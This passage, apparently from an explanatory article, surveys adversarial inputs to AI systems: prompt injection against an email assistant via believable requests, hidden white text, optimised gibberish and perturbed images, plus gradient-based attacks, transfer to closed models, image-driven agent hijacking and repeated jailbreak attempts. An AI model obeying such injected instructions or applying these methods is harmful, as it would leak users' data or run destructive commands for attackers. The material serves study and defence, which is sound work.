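# Human-plausible and machine-only adversarial inputs in AI security

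## What separates a human-plausible input from a machine-only one?

An adversarial input is one that an attacker makes or chooses so that an AI model errs or does something its operator or user did not want. The idea became prominent through image recognition, where Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a small change to a photograph's pixels, typically invisible to a person, could make a classifier label the photograph differently. Much of the later research looked only at small changes of this sort. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopted a broader definition, under which an input counts as adversarial because an attacker supplied it, whatever it looks like. That definition suits current systems better because chatbots, email assistants and voice agents take in text, pictures and sound from strangers, and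 an attacker can mislead them with a well-written lie as well as with altered pixels.

Some adversarial inputs look ordinary to people, while others work through signals that only the machine detects. The two can be hard to tell apart because an input can look ordinary as a whole even when its adversarial effect comes from a part that people can't see.

### One file, four emails

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant built on a large language model. The assistant reads incoming mail and attachments, opens files on a shared drive and sends messages. An outsider wants a salary spreadsheet from that drive but can only send email to an employee. Security researchers call a description of who attacks, what they want, what they know and what they can do a threat model. The outsider uses prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content that a model reads so that it acts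 for a third party instead of its user. She can do this in at least four ways.

An attacker can write an email that seems to come from the company's auditors, mentions the year-end review and asks for the current salary sheet by Thursday. An employee can read the whole email, including the sentence that makes the AI assistant act, and find nothing odd. In a human-plausible adversarial input like this one, the part that acts on the model is something a person perceives, understands and accepts as ordinary for the setting. Such requests seem to work better when they resemble normal work. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, attacked a fictitious banking agent and had the most success on tasks that already involved extracting data or authorising something. Most of the models they tested withheld passwords but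 gave up other personal data.

She can instead send a harmless newsletter and type her instruction in white letters on the white background. The employee sees only the newsletter, but software that extracts the text passes both the black and the white letters to the model. A hidden instruction is plain-language text that an attacker keeps from human view but that the model reads. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes an experiment in which two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, prepared answer sheets for an algebra quiz and solved a sixth problem that appeared nowhere on the visible page. They had noticed something odd about the document but solved the problem anyway.

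An attacker can also use a string of nonsense characters. A computer program searches for a sequence that pushes the model towards the attacker's goal, and the result looks like random typing. The employee notices the string but can't make sense of it, so it is an unintelligible input. Audio can be unintelligible in the same way. Gilmer and colleagues cite sounds that listeners hear as meaningless noise but devices interpret as voice commands.

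An attacker can also attach a photograph with altered pixels. An imperceptible perturbation is a change too small or too well masked for a person to notice. Attackers usually compute it by optimisation. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) built almost exactly this attack against LLaVA, an openly available model that handles images and text. Their image made the model answer any user message with a command to email that message to the attacker. As a baseline, they replaced the image with a nonsense string of 32 optimised text tokens, which worked less well than the images.

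A machine-only input is an adversarial input that works through something a person does not perceive or cannot understand. Hidden instructions, unintelligible inputs and imperceptible perturbations are all machine-only inputs.

The four emails require different knowledge from the attacker. Anyone who can write a credible letter can write the auditors' request. The image attack, as Bailey and colleagues ran it, requires white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's internal parameters, because the program has to calculate how changing each pixel would shift the output. With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. One way around that limit is to compute the attack on an open model and use it against a closed one. Success on the second model is called transfer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and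 Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, argue that white-box access is a realistic assumption even for commercial products, since many providers publish their audio models or closely related ones.

Researchers compare attacks by attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test requests, on which an attack achieves its goal. The rate depends heavily on what counts as the goal. Bailey and colleagues counted a leak only if the model produced a valid email command that contained the user's text. *VisInject* (2026), a study of altered images that an unsuspecting user uploads, counts a success whenever the target phrase or a close variant appears anywhere in the reply. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) defines the rate as the percentage of given inputs for which the attack can find an altered version that works. Percentages from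 these studies are therefore hardly comparable.

The company may respond to the newsletter by installing a filter that deletes white text. An attacker who knows about the filter and rewrites her email to get past it is an adaptive attacker. A defence is weak if it works only against attackers who don't know about it.

### Imperceptible and plausible

Research on audio attacks long judged stealth by whether people could hear the change. In *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021) argued that this standard conflates imperceptibility with plausibility. They studied voice biometrics, which banks and others use to identify callers. They call a sample imperceptible if and only if people cannot distinguish it from the attacker's original benign sample across a variety of listening conditions. They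 call it plausible if and only if people trained to recognise abnormal inputs for the application think it could have come through a natural channel, such as a noisy phone line.

A recording with an added hiss can be plausible without being imperceptible. Anyone who hears it next to the original can tell the two apart, but a bank employee who hears it alone may well blame a bad connection. Travers and colleagues observe that every imperceptible sample is plausible, but not every plausible sample is imperceptible. If nobody can tell an altered call from a genuine one, it will pass as genuine, but many recordings pass as genuine calls without sounding like any particular original.

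The implication assumes that the original input was ordinary for the application. An attacker could alter a pop song imperceptibly and play it to a bank's voice login, but a song would still be a strange thing for a caller to submit. The attack by Travers and colleagues starts from recorded speech, where the assumption is safe.

Travers and colleagues also hold that imperceptibility is hard, if not impossible, to prove. A claim of imperceptibility covers all listeners in all conditions, so a proper test would have to vary training, hearing, equipment, volume and background noise, and one attentive person with good headphones could refute it. The researchers found that volume and concentration changed what they themselves could hear in attack samples, even on fixed equipment. Plausibility is much easier to test. The experimenter picks an application, plays people a few normal and abnormal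 examples, and asks them to rate new samples as normal, abnormal or unsure. With this procedure, lightly trained listeners caught most of the commands that an earlier attack had hidden in songs. The researchers think attackers waste effort by pursuing imperceptibility, since an attack only has to be plausible to get past a human listener.

An attack may have to get past automated checks as well as people, and the terms for stealth distinguish between the two. An overt attack does not try to get past human listeners. A covert attack gets past them but trips automated checks somewhere in the processing chain, such as a check for odd frequencies. A surreptitious attack evades both the listeners and the checks.

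For images, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, give imperceptibility a mathematical form. Let $d^*(x, \tilde{x})$ stand for how different two images look to people, and let $\epsilon^*$ be the threshold below which people cannot tell them apart. The altered image $\tilde{x}$ is then imperceptibly different from the original $x$ when

$$d^*(x, \tilde{x}) \le \epsilon^*.$$

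The threshold may vary from image to image, and $d^*$ is hard to compute because it describes human vision. Laidlaw and colleagues substitute a distance calculated from a neural network's internal activations, which they checked against the judgements of paid online raters. Most studies use a cruder method and cap how much any single pixel value may change. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024), for instance, sets the cap at 16/256 of the scale, citing common practice.

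A numerical limit on pixel changes can be a misleading guide to what people will notice. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel looks subtle, though the change is large by pixel-wise measures. They add that what people notice depends on how much time they have and whether they have a reason to look for differences. A claim that an image change is "imperceptible" therefore often means only that the change stayed under the limit.

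### Why text needs a different test

Side-by-side comparison makes sense for pictures and sounds because people can't always see or hear small changes to them. But a reader comparing two different sentences will spot the difference, even if it is one letter. Morris and colleagues give an example in which changing "film" to "films" in a negative movie review makes a classifier label it positive, though the added letter is visible.

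They propose replacing indistinguishability with non-suspicion, meaning that the altered text "must appear to be unmodified" to a reader who hasn't seen the original. In their example, the opening of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" becomes "Am I gonna". The meaning and grammar survive, but the mix of language from different centuries makes the change noticeable. Non-suspicion also depends on context, since a sentence that passes in a kindergartner's homework may look wrong in an academic paper. This is close to Travers and colleagues' definition of plausibility, which also depends on the application.

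An adversarial text must still serve the attacker's purpose as well as avoid suspicion. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) therefore assess two properties separately in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* These are validity, which is whether readers still give the text the label they would have given the original, and naturalness, which falls as readers' suspicion of tampering rises. A blog post about that research, *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, gives the example of a hateful message whose key verb changes from "hate" to "love". The message gets past the filter, but the attacker achieves nothing because the hatred is gone. Suspicion also varies in degree, and Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) measure it with graded ratings in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*.

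Morris and colleagues' word "unmodified" implies that an original exists, but the attacker wrote the fake auditors' email from scratch. The earlier definition by Gilmer and colleagues fits this case better. It lets the attacker produce any input that would look real to a human. A human-plausible input is "ordinary" in this sense.

Hidden text is the exception to all of this, because an attacker who hides words from the page instead of changing the words on it can make an altered document look identical to the original. Howard's experiment used two quizzes that looked the same when rendered but had different underlying text.

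### Two questions that sort the cases

Two questions are enough to classify an adversarial input. Does the person accept the input as ordinary? Does the person perceive the part that acts on the model? Perceiving it here means both seeing or hearing it and making sense of it. The table applies these questions to the four emails and to a fifth, cruder one.

| Input | Accepted as ordinary? | Working part perceived and understood? | Class |
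|---|---|---|---|
| Believable request from "the auditors" | Yes | Yes | Human-plausible |
| Newsletter with white text on white | Yes | No, it is out of sight | Machine-only (hidden instruction) |
| Photograph with altered pixels | Yes | No, the change is too small | Machine-only (imperceptible perturbation) |
| String of nonsense characters | No | No, the reader sees it but cannot make sense of it | Machine-only (unintelligible input) |
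| Stranger's open demand that the assistant send the salary file | No | Yes | Neither: an overt attack |

The rows for the newsletter and the photograph show why one question is not enough. Both emails look as ordinary as the auditors' request, so a study that asked people only "does this look normal?" would group all three together. But an employee who grows suspicious can find the problem in the auditors' request by rereading it, which wouldn't help with the newsletter or the photograph.

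An audio attack by Chen and colleagues is hard to classify. They take a harmless recording, such as speech or music, and shape their signal to resemble natural reverberation, the echo that a room adds to sound. A user who asks a voice assistant about the recording hears nothing alarming, but in one of their tests the assistant looks up the user's calendar and emails the entries to the attacker. The recording as a whole is plausible in the sense of Travers and colleagues, but the signal is machine-only because the listener hears at most an echo, not an instruction.

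Chen and colleagues use "imperceptible" in that study's title, but they measured distortion against a copy of the recording with ordinary reverberation added, not against the dry original. The comparison is fair for their purpose, since a user has no dry original to compare it with. However, it supports the claim that the result sounds like a recording made in a room, which is closer to plausibility than to imperceptibility as Travers and colleagues define them.

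An attack in *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) is harder to classify. It alters a spoken question about the weather so that an audio model gives a harmful answer, and in a blind test listeners could still identify the spoken phrase. The study's stated concern is whether people recognise the words, not whether they can hear the alteration. But a listener can recognise a question through obvious interference and still wonder what is wrong with the recording. The alteration that causes the harmful answer is clearly machine-only, while the recognition test doesn't show whether people would accept the clip as ordinary.

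An input can be plainly visible and still be machine-only. In *SteeringFrames*, Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari (2026) put a decorative border around a photograph and optimise the border's pixels until it steers the model, for instance towards complying with harmful requests. The border takes up 23% of the image, so people can easily see it, but they cannot read anything in its pattern. In a small study, 15 volunteers chose the more suspicious image from each of a series of pairs. They picked the optimised frame over the same frame unoptimised in 60% of comparisons (95% interval 43% to 77%), where 50% would mean that the two looked equally suspicious. They picked images from four earlier attacks over the unoptimised frame in 75% to 94% of comparisons. The optimised frames therefore attract far less suspicion than the earlier attacks, but the sample is too small to show that they attract no more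 suspicion than unoptimised ones.

An input with altered wording, by contrast, is human-plausible if nothing seems wrong to the reader. The reader of "Skip the films" sees the changed word and knows what it means, though no reader could say why it changes the classifier's output. The category depends on what the person perceives, not on what causes the model's error.

One message can also contain both kinds of input. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails that target both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The visible text is meant to persuade the person, and the hidden instructions are meant for the assistant. It makes more sense to classify the two parts separately than to give the whole email one label.

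### Who the human is

"The person" in these questions has so far been an employee reading her mail. In other settings the person is someone else, which changes the value of stealth.

Sometimes the person who sees the input is the attacker. In a jailbreak, a user gives a model an input that gets it to produce what its developer forbids, and she has no reason to hide that input from herself. Bailey and colleagues therefore treat an image with no limit on visible change as the most relevant case for jailbreaks. People can also side with the attacker without carrying out the attack. Gilmer and colleagues describe an illegal stream of a boxing match, where the streamer crops or re-films the picture to evade a copyright-matching system. The viewers notice the changes but don't mind as long as they can follow the fight.

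If the user is innocent, she might stop the attack if she noticed it. Chen and colleagues use this to distinguish audio prompt injection from audio jailbreaks. In prompt injection, a third party tampers with a recording without seeing or controlling what the user asks about it, and the attack has to succeed while the user is listening. The attacker in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* has similar limits. He is an ordinary seller or poster on a website that someone else's AI agent visits. He can add text to his own listing or alter one image in it, but he cannot change about 95% of the pixels the agent sees. The study treats the altered image as the more realistic threat because it is hard to notice and offers "plausible deniability". A slightly grainy photograph is easier for a seller to explain than a listing that contains orders to AI agents. Users who miss the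 attack itself may still notice its consequences. Gilmer and colleagues point out that if a voice assistant confirms a purchase aloud, making the triggering sound seem innocent does little to hide the attack.

Reviewers are people whose job is to inspect inputs, such as content moderators, bank fraud investigators and guards beside face-recognition cameras. Gilmer and colleagues imagine guards who do not know the faces of banned visitors but watch for anything odd. To get past them, a disguise has to look like a real, mostly uncovered face, but it need not resemble any particular starting photograph. Reviewers may also have tools that ordinary users lack, which can change the class an input belongs to. For example, white text is invisible on the page, but a reviewer who reads the extracted text sees an overt instruction, while the auditors' request looks the same on the page and in the extracted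 text.

Often no person sees or hears the input. Chen and colleagues mention agents that automatically fetch audio and video from web pages and chat messages. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with a fake face also has no guard watching. In such cases, the classification has to rest on what a person would have perceived. An attacker who can count on nobody watching can send a nonsense string as freely as a polished letter, and needs to worry only about the model and any automatic filters.

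## How can a change nobody notices alter what a model does?

An image classifier takes in an image as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each possible label. During training, a loss function measures how far those scores are from the correct label, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the loss smaller. An attacker with white-box access can use the same loss function to adjust the image instead, keeping the parameters fixed and making the loss larger.

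She also wants the image to look the same as before, so she limits how far any pixel value may move. Let $x$ be the original image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $\delta$ the change. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

$\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, so limiting it to $\epsilon$ lets every value in the image change by up to $\epsilon$. Digital images usually store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, so an $\epsilon$ of 16/255 allows a shift of up to 16 levels. To get a particular wrong answer, an attacker runs a targeted attack, which minimises the loss for the label she has chosen.

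### Projected gradient descent

The loss of a deep network is too complicated a function of the pixels for anyone to find the exact maximum. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to train them. It works as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random image within $\epsilon$ of it.
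2. Run the image through the model and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives for each pixel value whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply.
4. Move every value by a small fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
5. If a value is now more than $\epsilon$ from where it began, put it back at the limit. This is the "projection".
6. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

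In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

The name says "descent" although the loss goes up, because the procedure is gradient descent on the negative of the loss.

Mądry and colleagues checked whether a climb of this kind gets stuck on minor peaks by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at widely separated altered images, but their final losses were nearly the same. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than projected gradient descent, which is why that method became the usual test of a defence.

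### How tiny changes add up

People can't see a change of one brightness level in 255, but such changes can affect a model. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains the effect with a simple model that multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds the results. To shift the total as far as possible, the attacker moves every value by $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. With $n$ values and weights of average size $m$, the total shifts by $\epsilon m n$.

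Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size. It has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and $\epsilon$ is 1/255. Each value contributes only about 0.00004 to the shift, but all the contributions point the same way:

$$\epsilon m n = \frac{0.01 \times 150{,}528}{255} \approx 5.9.$$

Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by the same amount. Most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is

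$$\epsilon m \sqrt{n} = \frac{0.01 \times 388}{255} \approx 0.015.$$

If the score is the log-odds of a label, a shift of 0.015 takes the model's probability for that label from 5% to about 5.07%. The change that shifts the score by 5.9 moves no pixel further than the other change does, but it can take the probability from 5% to 95%.

The aligned change has $\sqrt{n}$ times the effect of the random one, where $n$ is the number of values in the input. That factor is 388 here, but would be 10 for an input of 100 values. The example assumes that weights stay at 0.01 however large the image is. If they shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead, the aligned shift still grows with $\sqrt{n}$, while the random one stays constant.

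This is also why a model can handle camera noise well but fail on a computed change of the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images with random noise as large as the attack's changes. It still misread 86.2% of the attacked digits, only slightly better than the 89.4% for a similar network trained without noise.

A deep network stacks many weighted sums with nonlinear steps in between, so its effective weights change as the image changes. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that popular networks are still close to linear over short distances, because near-linear networks are easier to train. As evidence, they cited the success of the fast gradient sign method, an attack that moves every value by the full $\epsilon$ in one step. Later measurements count against the strict version of this argument. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined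 networks along the straight line from an image to its attacked version. The two images lay in different linear regions, and the network was more nonlinear in the attack's direction than in random directions. Mądry and colleagues also found successful changes that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image.

The linear example therefore shows that the attacker's power comes from the number of inputs she can change together. It does not reliably predict which changes will fool a particular network, so the stronger attack recomputes the gradient at every step.

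### Sound and text

A recording is also a long list of numbers, so the same arithmetic applies. But a fixed limit on how much each number can change is a poor guide to what people will hear, because that depends on what else is playing. In auditory masking, a loud sound at one frequency makes quieter sounds at certain other frequencies inaudible. Audio compression uses this effect to discard sounds that listeners wouldn't hear.

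Attackers can hide a signal among the sounds that audio compression discards because listeners can't hear them. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) describes an attack that first computes the original recording's masking threshold, the level below which added sound should go unheard. At each round of optimisation, the attack penalises any part of the added signal above that threshold, so the signal gradually moves underneath the loud parts of the recording. It raises the penalty after a run of successes and lowers it after a long run of failures, as it searches for the least audible signal that still makes a speech recogniser transcribe the attacker's phrase. Listeners in the study found the results less noticeable than those of a baseline attack that limits only the overall size of the change, but the recogniser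 made more errors in the attacker's phrase.

A pixel's brightness can change from 128 to 129, but even the smallest edit to a word, such as "film" to "films", changes a whole character. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026), a survey, describes a change to an image as addition to its pixels and a change to a text as manipulation of its tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. A small change to a text therefore means a change to only a few tokens, which readers can still see. A language model converts tokens into lists of continuous numbers, and an attacker with white-box access can adjust those numbers as finely as she likes. But to send the attack in an email, she has to convert the numbers back into characters, and the ones an optimiser picks tend to look like gibberish. Lookalike letters and zero-width characters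 are exceptions that readers don't notice, but they work because of how software displays text, not because the change is small.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models' parameters private, so attackers have to develop this kind of attack on an open model, called a surrogate, and rely on it transferring to the private one.

The linear account suggests why a change that fools one model might also fool another. A harmful change only has to point roughly along the gradient, and models that learn the same task from similar data end up with similar weights. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues used a deep network to create adversarial digits, then tested a simple linear classifier on them. When both models misclassified a digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

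Using several surrogates at once helps because a change that fools all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) reproduces results from such an experiment on image classifiers. The attackers optimised images against four networks, and a fifth, which they had not used, was between 0% and 6% accurate on those images. Any wrong label counted as a success, which is much easier to achieve than a specific wrong label.

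The choice of surrogate also affects how often an attack succeeds. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) reports that one attack method on systems that match images with text succeeded against unseen models an average of 47% of the time with one surrogate and 71% with another.

For some goals, transfer largely fails. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimised images to make open models answer harmful requests, and tested them on more than 40 models. Every image worked on the models it was optimised against, but almost none worked on any other, even when the two models shared an image encoder or a language model, and even when the image was optimised against eight models together. Transfer was partial between near-copies, such as models that differed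 only in some extra training data. On these near-copies, a score for harmful and useful answers rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. Optimising against eight models very similar to the target brought the score close to its ceiling, but someone attacking a closed product is unlikely to have eight near-copies of it.

### Closed commercial models

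Getting a closed model to misdescribe a picture is far easier. The attacker picks a source image, such as a pizza, and a target image, such as elephants, then alters the source until several open image encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers for a language model, give it nearly the same numbers as the target. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows this example. GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all used through their ordinary browser interfaces, described the altered pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings.

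Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tested such an attack on ten commercial models, with 1,000 source images and an $\epsilon$ of 16/255. They used three open encoders as surrogates and never queried the target models while computing the changes. The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average, with rates of 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6. Two attacks published in 2025 reached 36.2% and 44.0% on the same ten models. The altered images also lowered average accuracy on specific questions about the pictures from 60.7% to 16.1% across six models. More reasoning did not reliably protect the models, and on GPT-5.5 the attack's success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with a high reasoning setting.

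Newer models are somewhat less vulnerable. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested their attack on five recent models in August 2026, with the same $\epsilon$. It succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, compared with 75.0% on six slightly older models. Among the recent models, the success rate ranged from 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

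Both studies count an attack as successful when another language model gives the descriptions of the altered image and the target image at least about half the maximum similarity score. This shows that the attacked model misidentified the image, but not that the attacker can control the wording of the reply.

This may be why misdescription transfers and image jailbreaks mostly don't. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) argues that text is the data these models have in common, while a picture acts more like a push on a model's internal activity, which is organised differently in each model. Consistent with this, the study's text jailbreaks transferred between the kind of models on which image jailbreaks had failed. But if that were the whole explanation, misdescription shouldn't transfer either. Different encoders probably also represent the content of pictures in similar ways, which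 would explain why it does. Nie and colleagues found strong similarities between the later layers of their surrogates and those of two open target models. An image jailbreak also depends on how a system connects its encoder to its language model, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing only the training stages of that connection stopped the transfer. The two explanations are compatible, but none of these studies directly tested them together.

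In all these attacks, the attacker computes a new change for every picture. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) sets the harder goal of finding a single change that, added to any picture, makes unknown models identify that picture as the same target.

### One encoder, several uses

Many applications reuse the same open encoder. CLIP, for example, turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, and a photograph of a dog should get numbers close to those for the words "a photo of a dog". One program may use these numbers to classify pictures, another to write captions and a third to search a photo library. An attacker who knows the encoder can therefore try to affect all these programs with one image, even if she knows nothing else about them.

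Sawai and Zhou (2026), in *GapAttack*, study how well this works. Their attacker has white-box access to the encoder, none to the programs behind it, and a generous $\epsilon$ of 32/255. The obvious approach is to push the picture's numbers towards those of a chosen phrase. But in practice, pictures and phrases occupy separate regions of the shared space, and the distance between them is known as the modality gap. A picture pushed hard towards a phrase can end up among the phrases, where a captioning program trained on pictures may handle it badly. GapAttack keeps it on the picture side. Let $z$ be the numbers for the altered picture, $t$ those for the target phrase, and $\hat g$ the direction from the average picture to the average phrase. The attack maximises

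$$\langle z, t\rangle + \lambda \,\langle t - z, \hat g\rangle,$$

where the first term rewards similarity to the phrase, the second rewards staying on the picture side, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

On 350 photographs, GapAttack made a classifier choose the attacker's label every time. It made a captioning program produce a caption that fit the attacker's label 57.4% of the time, compared with 44.0% without the second term. The captioning test was lenient because the target only had to rank among the ten best matches out of 1,000 labels, but unaltered pictures passed it only 2.0% of the time. Classification is easier to attack because the target label only has to score higher than the other labels, whereas a captioning program has to turn the numbers into a sentence. Results for image search were mixed, and the second term hurt more often than it helped.

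Ordinary image processing can weaken the attack. Saving the images as moderately compressed JPEG files lowered GapAttack's best captioning result on a second encoder, ImageBind, from 56% to 35%. Sawai and Zhou had not designed the attack to survive compression. Jia and colleagues optimised theirs under varied brightness and colour, and the same JPEG setting lowered its success rate on six commercial models only from 85.5% to 80.3%.

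### From a wrong description to a wrong action

Controlling an AI agent takes more than a wrong description, because the model has to produce a particular command, the surrounding software has to accept it, and the command has to take effect. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured each stage separately in *AgentHijack*. They placed an optimised picture on a web page that an agent visited during a harmless task. The picture was in plain view, but its pixels could differ from the starting image by at most about 32 brightness levels. The aim was to make the agent open a terminal and run a command, such as one that deletes a folder.

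In 600 trials on five open models, the target text appeared in 84.5%, the software recognised it as the intended action in 47.0%, and the computer changed as intended in 20.3%. Liu and colleagues had white-box access to each model and trained the image to work at a fixed place on a known page, so their results are weak evidence of how well an attack would work against a closed agent on an unfamiliar page.

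There is less evidence on closed models. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) gave altered screenshots to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked each for a single click. The paper warns that this does not estimate the risk for an agent working over many steps. An altered image can still cause a wrong action without containing a command if it makes the agent misidentify what it sees. An agent told to buy a blue backpack, for example, may buy a different item that it mistakes for one. The attacker then influences one choice but does not gain general control of the agent.

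### Whether people really notice nothing

According to Goodfellow, researchers limit the size of a change to $\epsilon$ so that the correct label stays the same, and $\epsilon$ should be as large as that allows. He calls it a common misconception that the limit is meant to make changes imperceptible. He regards the set-up as a "toy game" for basic research, with little relevance to practical security.

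A real attacker who makes smaller changes to avoid being noticed succeeds less often. When Nie and colleagues halved $\epsilon$ from 16/255 to 8/255, average success on six commercial models fell from 81.4% to 47.7%. Laidlaw and colleagues tested 14 types of altered image on paid raters. What the raters noticed correlated only moderately with a standard pixel-by-pixel distance (0.58), but more strongly with the best distance based on a neural network's activations (0.85).

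People can also respond to a change without noticing it. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed et al., 2018) reports an experiment with changes computed to fool a group of image networks. People saw each altered picture for less than a tenth of a second and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The changes pushed them towards the same wrong answers as the networks. Turning only the added pattern upside down removed most of the effect, so the changes were not just making the pictures harder to see.

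Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) dropped the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They showed people two altered versions of one picture, such as a vase altered towards "cat" and the same vase altered towards "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat. People chose the "cat" version more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two levels out of 255. The effect is weak, however. People had to choose between two pictures that both plainly showed a vase, whereas a network given such a picture may confidently classify it as a cat.

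One explanation is that the changes contain real information. Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that images contain many faint patterns that help to predict the label but that a small change can erase or reverse. Networks use these patterns because training rewards anything that predicts the label, while people rely mostly on sturdier cues such as shape. To test this, they altered each training picture slightly towards a different class and relabelled it as that class, so a dog altered towards "cat" was labelled a cat. The whole collection looked mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained only on it classified unaltered pictures far better than chance, which it could only have learned to do from the faint patterns.

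This would help explain transfer, since networks trained on similar pictures should pick up the same patterns. It also fits what Nie and colleagues found when they amplified the changes made by their attack, which was outlines resembling the target object. But the account does not cover every case, because in a published reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran constructed changes that fooled one network, did not transfer to others and gave a new network nothing useful to learn about real pictures. Some adversarial changes therefore exploit real patterns in the data, and others exploit accidents of a single model. The image jailbreaks that failed to transfer for Schaeffer and colleagues may be closer to the second kind.

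## Why does ordinary-looking content mislead a model?

An attacker often does not need to compute a perturbation, because every model gets some ordinary inputs wrong and the attacker can search for one of those instead. A classifier may mistake a bird photographed from an odd angle for a bicycle, and a politely worded email may get an assistant to send a file it should have withheld.

### Searching for natural mistakes

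*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) lists "guess-and-check" among the known ways to fool an image classifier. The attacker tries inputs that the model seems likely to misclassify and keeps the ones that work. This requires only black-box access to the model.

An unrestricted adversarial example is any input that the model gets wrong even though people agree on the right answer. The definition doesn't require an original image or a limit $\epsilon$ on changes to it, because people's agreement determines the correct label.

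Brown and colleagues proposed a contest to test defences against such inputs. A defender submits a model that labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers get the model's code and parameters and may submit any picture. They break the defence if the human judges unanimously see an unambiguous bird in even one picture that the model labels "bicycle", or the other way round. The first defence to survive for 90 days earns half the prize pool. A model could avoid all errors by always abstaining, so each entry must also correctly label at least 80% of a private set of normal pictures.

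The task, telling birds from bicycles, is deliberately easy, and existing classifiers could already reach perfect accuracy on a standard test set. But such a test measures accuracy on randomly drawn pictures, while an attacker searches for pictures the model gets wrong. A model that misclassifies one picture in a million would pass almost any such test but still lose the contest to an attacker who found such a picture.

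The same reasoning applies to attacks that rarely work. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ = 2% on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in $k$ = 100 tries is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. That chance exceeds 50% after 35 tries and 95% after 149. A defender who tests the same attack once will most likely see it fail.

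### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The formula overstates the attacker's chances because some targets are harder than others. Suppose an attack works 4% of the time on half of all requests and never on the rest. The average success rate is still 2% for a single try, but only 49% after 100 tries, because repetition doesn't help with requests on which the attack never works.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a milder version of this in data from repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. On any single request, the chance that every try fails shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average over all requests improved much more slowly on Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini, roughly according to

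$$-\log(\text{average success rate after } k \text{ tries}) \approx a k^{-b},$$

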